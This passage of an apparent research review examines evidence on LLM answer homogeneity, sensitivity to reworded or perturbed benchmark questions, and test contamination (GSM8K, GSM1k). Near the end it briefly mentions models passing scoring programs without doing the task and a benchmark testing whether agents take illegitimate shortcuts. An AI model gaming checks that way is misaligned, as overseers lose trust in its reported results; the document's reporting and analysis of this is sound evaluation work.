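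Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 answers came from about 8 models. If every model had its own way of answering, they would all have come from one.

The paper's best-known example is the metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of all 1,250 answers shows a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

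### A fairer baseline

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But the answers in most of those pairs respond to different requests and share no topic, whereas any two sensible metaphors about time share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better baseline in the original answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them for 43 of the models. They measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and one about a thief who steals hours. To decide which ideas differ, they used a clustering algorithm on 50 requests and, separately, had Claude Fable 5 label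 100 answers to each of 15 requests. The median similarity between different ideas was 0.72 by clustering and 0.70 by labelling. Many such pairs also passed the thresholds that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as signs of convergence:

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
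| Different ideas, by AI labels | 54% | 20% |

Two answers can therefore pass the 0.8 threshold without sharing an idea. But the original pairs pass it two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains after the correction.

That ratio is approximate. The 61% comes from a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs. But they seem to have made the chart behind it with their usual procedure, which counts each set of 50 answers once, by its average similarity. If so, the two percentages measure different things. The 61% also concerns answers from a single model, while the different-idea pairs can come from different models, whose answers tend to be less alike.

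The count of 8 models has a similar problem. A random draw of 50 answers from the pool would include about 22 of the 25 models, so 8 lies between complete separation and complete mixing. Nobody has worked out the expected count for 25 writers with different ideas answering the same request.

### One dominant metaphor

To check the claim of two clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for metaphors about time and collected 750 answers. They used Claude Fable 5 to record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. In the original answers from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief was second at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%.

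So the answers contain one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, with no sizeable second cluster. The two-dimensional plot was misleading because two dimensions leave out most of the variation among the answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured between 25% and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and embedding model.

Even with the corrected description, the answers about time are very similar. A river appears in 90.2% of them, so two answers drawn at random would both mention one about 81% of the time. However, time was an unusually narrow topic. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed in advance, which included love, travel and food, it had the most similar answers within each model. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that the labeller could classify.

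These figures do not show that models are less varied than people, because neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many people asked for a metaphor might also choose that one. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. A suitable baseline would take one answer from each of many people, since the concern is that the output of a few models will replace the writing of many people.

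Such comparisons exist for other tasks. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the responses. Another study asked models to list unrelated words, and "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the lists.

### Asking for something less obvious

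In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found that much of the similarity between outputs remained under min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as concluding that the solution has to come from training, but the paper's current text presents training as one part of a broader approach. The min-p test would not support the stronger conclusion, because the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other ways of changing how people use a model.

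Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed the prompt, testing five new wordings on the 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to avoid whatever metaphor most language models would choose. They measured diversity with effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the answers spread over and, like the Vendi score, is calculated from eigenvalues. The poet prompt raised effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 within models, and from 43.7 to 120.2 when they pooled the answers of all the models. Answer length does not explain the gains, since the wording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

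By Claude's labels, the effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 with the plain prompt to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings, but the share of answers that Claude could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of the unclassified answers may contain new ideas, and others may just be obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

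The reanalysis supports the basic finding of repetition but not the two-cluster description. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 within their own 15 models, close to the original result. The labels, which do not rely on embeddings, also show that one idea often dominates. We still do not know how large the effect is compared with ordinary human agreement.

### Why assistants make a poor control group

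We could measure the similarity between assistants perfectly and still not know whether preference training caused it, because nearly every widely used assistant has had preference training. Assistants are also trained on overlapping web text and sometimes on each other's outputs, which could make them similar too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and list pretraining data, preference training, memorisation and contamination as possible causes.

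*Artificial Hivemind* includes some evidence about one possible mechanism. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item, and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The ratings and scores correlated less well when the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues infer that reward models score some answers above others that people like equally, a difference that training would then amplify.

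That may be true, but part of the drop comes from the narrower range of quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error have the same standard deviation. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If we keep only answers of similar quality, which halves the standard deviation of quality, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the errors are no larger. The result therefore does not show that reward models are especially bad at judging answers of similar quality.

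### Random numbers, games and poems

Comparing a base model with its own trained versions better isolates the effect of training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 base models against four trained versions of each. Three came from successive stages of Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), and the fourth was Meta's own assistant.

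When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the trained versions all chose 7 far too often. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform, but 7 was still the most common, so training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. The SFT models were the least biased of the trained versions.

When asked for ten random numbers in a row, all the models used the digits more evenly, and at 70B the three Tülu versions were closer to uniform than the base model. The Tülu versions did this by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The base models also most often produced three repeats, but every trained version most often produced none.

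West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek, in which the model picks a hiding place and an opponent gets one guess. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move, so any predictability was costly. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Version | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
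|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

In rock paper scissors, the Tülu models lost at least twice as many points from DPO as from SFT. In hide and seek, they lost more from SFT, though they still lost over 30 points from DPO. The most harmful stage depended on the task, as it did in Olmo 3. The final stage made little difference.

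These games measure unpredictability rather than skill. A model that ignored the rules and named moves at random would get a perfect score, so the base models may have done well partly because they understood the game less. But the trained models' mistakes look systematic, since their moves were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

The third test used four-line poems from the 70B base model and two of its trained versions, Meta's assistant and the final Tülu model. For each of four subjects, human raters compared pairs of poems from a set of 15, five per model, and West and Potts used these comparisons to determine the winner. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, which had about a 1 in 81 chance of happening if each model was equally likely to win. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and its poems had the lowest median rank when raters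 judged which they preferred. Raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

If preference data from other sources follows the same pattern, preference training would favour pleasant poems without rewarding original ones. But the test included only 20 poems per model, and the originality of single poems is not the same as diversity, since a model could repeat one highly original poem every time.

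West and Potts also plotted their results against scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that versions with higher benchmark scores tended to be less random. All ten points are versions of Llama 3.1, and the trained versions score better on the leaderboard and worse on randomness, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between base and trained models. It does not show that selecting models by benchmark scores reduces diversity.

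### Making a base model sound like an assistant

A base model also becomes repetitive if its prompt resembles the start of an assistant's reply. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) gave three base models the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and sampled 100 completions. With this prompt alone, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added to the start of the prompt, 87% of Llama's completions compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo 3 7B's and 76% of Qwen3 8B's compared it to a thief.

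This complements Yun and colleagues' finding that assistants give more varied answers without the chat template. A base model has learned from many kinds of writing, and a bare prompt could be continued in many of them. A friendly opening narrows the likely continuations to text in which a helpful assistant offers a familiar metaphor.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the narrowness comes from pretraining and that SFT mostly reveals it. They tested this by training the Llama base model on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors about subjects other than the five test topics. The model favoured one comparison for four of the five topics, although the training data contained none of these comparisons. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. Adding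 a deliberately odd metaphor, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect.

They infer from this that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own results contradict this, because the model learned an odd comparison for time when it appeared five to seven times in the data. The much larger SFT datasets used for real assistants could easily repeat a habit that often.

The convergence in base models could come from text written by assistants. Recent base models may have been trained on many AI-written replies from the web, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's pretraining data included text in the style of an assistant. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before 2022 would help to show whether assistants are the source. If that model still produced the river nearly every time after "Sure! Happy to help.", the preference would have to come from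 human writing.

Fortier and colleagues also measured similarity on Infinity-Chat100 after each stage of training for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests after SFT, and DPO and RLVR raised it only slightly. This suggests that preference training is not the main cause of the similarity on these requests. How much SFT contributed is unknown, because the base models could not be tested the same way. Using the same embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues also found a similarity of about 0.7 between answers that express different ideas.

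### Counting only usable outputs

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models were more diverse than SFT models once invalid programs no longer counted towards diversity. This was because many more of the 32 programs they generated per prompt were valid. Those valid programs were more repetitive than the SFT models' valid programs.

Both results can hold at once. For example, an SFT model might generate 32 programs, of which 10 run, with 9 distinct behaviours among them. After preference training, 28 might run, with 14 distinct behaviours. Half of the working programs would then be duplicates, up from a tenth, but the user would have 14 distinct working programs instead of 9.

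This advantage may not last with more samples. If the trained model can produce few other programs, its count will level off, while the SFT model may keep producing new ones along with its failures. The pass@k curves for mathematics cross for a similar reason. Shypula and colleagues stopped at 32 samples and suggest that later work check whether some models run out of new programs sooner. Their comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning seems to rest on only three trained models, all from the Tülu 3 family, each tested with three prompt styles.

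For stories, preference training lowered the dissimilarity of pairs but raised the product of their dissimilarity and the two stories' quality scores. GPT-4.1-mini judged both dissimilarity and quality. Weighting by quality can easily reverse the result. Two stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a dissimilarity of 0.8 score 0.13, while two with a quality of 0.9 each and a dissimilarity of 0.3 score 0.24. The weighted score is reasonable for someone choosing between those two models, but its increase does not mean that preference training gave the model a wider range of plots.

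Lake and colleagues made a related argument in 2025, attributing much of the apparent loss of diversity to quality control and fuller answers. For example, a base model asked why the Roman Empire fell might give a single cause that changes with each attempt, while an assistant might list the same five causes every time. The assistant would score low on per-input diversity because its answers are nearly identical, but a reader would learn more from any one of them. Similarly, 132 of the 750 answers in the time-metaphor data offered several metaphors instead of choosing one.

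This explanation works for questions whose answers can be combined into a list. It works less well for stories, since a reader who asks for one story does not want several. It also can't explain the results for games, where each reply is a single move, or the narrowing among correct solutions in Olmo 3. Quality control and fuller answers probably account for a good part of the loss of diversity on informational questions and much less of it elsewhere.

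### Three years of releases

If newer assistants go through more training of the same kinds, their answers might be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) report such a trend in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, on Infinity-Chat100 and the Alternate Uses Task, an established creativity test that asks for unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer.

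Patel and colleagues sorted the models by release date into nine groups, compared answers from different providers within each group, and fitted a straight line to the average embedding distance between those answers. On the Alternate Uses Task, the distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On Infinity-Chat100, which is closer to everyday use, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no single model was responsible for the decline, they refitted the line 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and it sloped downwards every time.

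The larger decline could be an effect of length. Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text and did not control how long it was. Suppose that any two uses have a similarity of s = 0.2, and that the embedding of a list behaves like the average of its k items. Two lists with no uses in common then have a distance of

1 − s / ( s + (1 − s)/k )

which is 0.50 for lists of four and 0.40 for lists of six. Two extra items per list would be enough to produce the reported decline, even if the individual ideas were as varied as ever. Real embeddings are not simple averages, so this shows only that length could matter, not that it did. But *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that the newer models in its sample wrote longer answers than earlier ones such as GPT-3.5. It also found that each model kept a recognisable style of its own.

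The mix of providers also changed. The early groups contain few models, and more companies joined later, so the average distance could fall just because the newcomers resemble one another. The resampling does not correct for this, because it changes which model represents a provider but not which providers are in each group. It also does not vary the prompts, and the Alternate Uses Task used only ten objects.

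Patel and colleagues also took only one answer per model for each prompt. Two models' answers can grow more similar because their most common answers converge or because each model's answers become less varied, and one answer per model is not enough to tell which happened. They suggest that models are becoming less creative, but similarity between models does not measure creativity, since two models could both improve and still give similar answers.

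A better test would keep the same providers throughout, ask for a fixed number of uses, embed each use separately and sample every model many times. The other evidence shows little sign of a steady trend. Schaeffer and colleagues' mostly newer models repeated themselves about as much as the earlier models in *Artificial Hivemind*, and a smaller share of their metaphors for time were rivers (80.5% against 90.2%). The two sets of models differ in too many ways for this comparison to rule out a trend.

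## Tests that reword the question

Rewording a question tests robustness rather than diversity. If training for benchmark scores teaches a model superficial features of the test, the models with the highest scores could also be the ones whose scores drop most when the questions are reworded.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. These were MMLU and TruthfulQA, along with tests of school science (ARC), mathematics (MathQA), logic (LogiQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The changes fall into four groups:

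- Word-level changes add typos or stray spaces, delete common words, or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o rewrite the question.

Some of these changes are much harsher than ordinary rewording. By default, the software gives each word a 50% chance of being picked for typos, but it leaves equations unchanged. Based on the checks described earlier, the meaning was nearly always preserved, and three annotators gave scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 to about 98% of the paraphrases they rated.

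The table shows accuracy on the original questions and the percentage points lost to the worst change in each group. The last column is the average across all 15 changes, calculated from the results that Romanou and colleagues publish for each.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average of four groups | Average of 15 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
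| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
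| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

Paraphrasing is the change most like another person asking the same question, and it lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.2 points or less. Typos, missing words and stray characters caused most of the drop in scores.

### Capability and sensitivity

Every model lost accuracy, but the table shows no evidence that more capable models are more brittle. Across the eight models, the correlation between original accuracy and the average drop for the four groups is −0.85, so more accurate models tended to lose less. This trend depends mostly on one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the correlation is −0.30, which could easily be chance with only seven models.

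Word-level changes lowered all eight models' scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points, but drops of this size take away a larger share of a weak model's margin above guessing. If guessing scores about 25%, Llama 3.1 8B began 18.5 points above it and lost half of that margin, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost about an eighth of its margin. However, each model's average drop depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the word-level drop ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

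Accuracy on the original questions is also a poor guide to capability here, since GPT-5 scored below Qwen3 4B. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and acknowledge that this understates what it can do. Ten of the 15 changes lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. One of these, changing the spacing around punctuation, lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Such similar losses may reflect some difference between runs rather than a reaction to particular wordings, but with one run per condition there is no way to tell.

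Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes were small. They compared rankings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0.94 when two neighbouring models swap places. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 for added line breaks, which reordered the models considerably. Some swaps would probably have happened if the original questions had simply been run again, because the two 70B Llama models started only 1.7 points apart. A test with a single wording is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores, but it can still separate Qwen3 32B from Llama 3.1 8B.

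### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer and still be marked wrong because the scoring software doesn't expect the answer in that form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers to five of the benchmarks in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options or extracted an answer by fixed rules. The alternative used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

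On ARC, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under conventional scoring by fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With an AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On MATH, where the fixed rules could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

Rankings also became steadier. On GPQA, the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.15 to 0.50 for four open-weight models. The main comparison shows a rise to 0.90, which overstates the change because that figure covers all seven models instead of four.

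Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA. Hua and colleagues take the consistent results on the other 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. But average accuracy can stay steady even when the results on individual questions change, and those changes matter to a user who asks only once.

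The objection applies to part of *Brittlebench*, whose multiple-choice scoring reads only the letter that a model puts inside an answer tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks surrounded the question. Random guessing would score over 20%, so many of the model's responses probably contained no readable answer. The same problem may well inflate the 21.6-point loss from padding shown for this model in the table.

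Romanou and colleagues also tested two models on GSM8K, and the results look similarly suspect. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 53.8% of the original problems, whereas *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reported 76% for the older and much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct when given eight worked examples. Augmentation raised the 70B model's score to 65.6%. Adding a persona can't teach a model arithmetic, so the added text may have changed how the model presented its answers.

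In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which they could not extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8 points on average, so scoring does not explain the whole drop. In the main results, the same three changes lowered it by 4.3 to 6.5 points. Unreadable answers may account for only some of the difference between the two results, because the analyses also weight the benchmarks differently.

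The largest drops were on HumanEval, where word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. These drops need a different explanation from the other results, because the models copied broken words such as "numbe r" into their programs. The programs do fail, but a HumanEval problem is partly code, and splitting words in code does more than reword a request.

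### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Changing the numbers in a problem changes its answer, so a memorised answer no longer helps. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also wrote versions with an extra clause that looks relevant but isn't. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, and the added clause says that five of Sunday's were smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190.

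These are the percentages correct for five of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The scores on the new versions are weak evidence for this, because GPT-4o and o1-mini did about as well on them as on the originals.

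Even the larger drops are uncertain. A 2025 critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), objected that the statistical test treated each model's original score as exact. The score is an estimate from 100 problems, and at 87% it has a standard error of 3.4 points. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a problem would not randomly succeed on some versions of it and fail on others.

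The figures from Mirzadeh and colleagues allow an estimate of how often a model gets one version of a problem right and another wrong. Each of the 50 test sets contains one version of every problem, so squaring the standard deviation of the scores (in percentage points) and dividing by 100 estimates the part of the variance in correctness that comes from the prompt. Doubling this gives a chance of about 18% for Gemma 2 9B and 7% for GPT-4o. By this measure too, the stronger model is more consistent, though neither is the ideal reasoner they describe.

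Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the number test on 20 of the open-weight models, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for Python code instead of written arithmetic. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had not intended, and this explained half of the remaining cases. With only 100 templates, a real drop may not reach significance. Still, these results give good reason to doubt that the drop is general, and the larger numbers plausibly explain why 21 of the original 25 models did better on the old problems.

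The irrelevant clauses caused much bigger drops, too big to be sampling error. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, examines whether the clauses were really irrelevant. Apple had not released them, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones in the same style, then had GPT-5.5 judge whether a reasonable solver might take each one into account. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, some of a player's three-point baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers, which changes the total.

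With all the clauses included, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 again showed the large drop. With only the 117 clauses included, they lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version tested was the one current when the original study appeared, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why its drop disappeared.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't rule out a weakness in the 2024 models. An AI chose the 117 clauses, and clauses that one AI recognises as irrelevant may be the ones that other AIs can easily ignore. A second AI auditor would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drops were negligible on its selection too. Some of the original failures are also hard to excuse. When one problem gave the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and asked what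 the buyer should pay now, o1-preview wrongly took off 10%.

### Typos and reasoning

A model that reasons at length has more chances to notice a typo and work out what the user meant. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found no such benefit. They altered one letter in 10% of the words in four benchmarks, either by substituting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. These are the average percentages correct for some of the models:

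| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning than without it. But Zhu and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on only 100 items per benchmark, so the 5.7-point gap between GPT-5.4's neighbouring-key scores with and without reasoning is only about twice its standard error. The difference between large and small models is clearer for swapped letters, which lowered the OpenAI models' scores by 5 to 9 points and those of the four small open-weight models by 13 to 17.

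Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the way misspelt words split into unusual tokens, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. Fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt without splitting any words, barely affected accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect varies widely between their experiments. Neighbouring-key typos at the same rate lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points in the main test, 5 in a test that controlled for length, and 38 in a trial with 100 problems.

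They also found that most of the failures on GSM8K involved changed numbers, so some of the changes may have altered the meaning of the question. For example, swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, a valid number that leads to a different answer.

Other results on reasoning are mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only slightly reduced the number of points it lost to word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that score a trajectory against a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the instruction's wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive to it.

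Larger models in that study also tended to be more sensitive to wording than smaller ones from the same family. This is the best evidence here that brittleness can grow with scale. But the models were scoring trajectories, which is a different task from answering questions. A weak model that gave every trajectory a similar score would look robust even though its scores were of little use.

### Before and after training

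None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that instruction-tuned models still do worse with valid phrasings they did not see in training, although training on many phrasings of an instruction might be expected to make them more consistent. The problem therefore persists after instruction tuning, but this research does not show whether the tuning made it better or worse.

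Mirzadeh and colleagues did test several base models alongside their instruction-tuned versions, but most of these pairs are unusable. The published table gives both versions of Llama 3 8B exactly the same score on the new problems, 74.6%, although their scores on the original 100 differ by 13 points. The Gemma pairs have identical scores on the new problems too, so somebody probably copied results from one row to another. Only the two Mistral 7B pairs have separate figures:

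| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base | 48.0 | 41.1 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, instruction-tuned | 42.0 | 30.5 | 11.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 44.0 | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, instruction-tuned | 56.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 |

The drop is larger after instruction tuning in both pairs, by 2 and 4.6 points, but each original score has a standard error of about 5 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

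The published checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 would allow a much better test. Researchers could give the checkpoints from before and after DPO the same reworded questions, run every wording several times, and have a judge read the answers. Comparing the base model with the SFT model would be harder, because a base model may not put its answer in the requested form. Measured robustness could then rise after SFT only because more answers follow that form.

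## Fresh test items and benchmark audits

Rewording a question leaves the underlying problem the same. To test whether a high score reflects ability, researchers can also write new problems of the same kind, or audit the existing problems and the program that scores the answers.

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability for several reasons. The model may have seen the test problems during training, or practised the test's format until it does better there than elsewhere. Its developer may have tested many versions and published the luckiest result. Or the model may have passed the scoring program's checks without doing the task. No single check catches all of these. New problems, for example, expose memorised answers but not practice on the format, because they have the same format.

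### New problems for an old benchmark

Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data. The simplest filter deletes any training text that shares a long run of words with a test item. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, cites research showing that paraphrased items and datasets derived from a benchmark can get past such filters. Some developers therefore compare meanings too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders can't run this check on most leading models, because the developers don't publish the training data.

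Researchers can write problems that no model has seen. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

To keep the difficulty equal, the researchers matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release each scored about the same on both sets.

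The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance doesn't explain a drop that large. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The models with inflated scores could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

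A small drop doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean. Suppose a model can solve a share a of all such problems by itself and has memorised the answers to a share m of the old ones. Memory helps only with problems it would otherwise get wrong, so on average

old score − new score = m(1 − a)

If a model has memorised 20% of the answers, the gap between its scores on the original and fresh items is 8 points when it can solve 60% of the questions without memorisation, but only 1 point when it can solve 95%. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation for the leading models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and they think it unlikely that the company removed test items only from its largest model's data.

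Contamination doesn't fully explain the drops either. The researchers measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K test, as a rough sign of whether the model had seen that text before. The rank correlation between this likelihood and the drop was 0.36, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. (The abstract gives 0.36 as r², but the main text describes it as the correlation.) A Mistral model trained with reinforcement learning had one of the largest drops, although it gave the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop.

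Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores. GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much about leading models, so these results are mostly of historical interest, but they show why looking for leaked test items is not enough.

### Practice on the test's format

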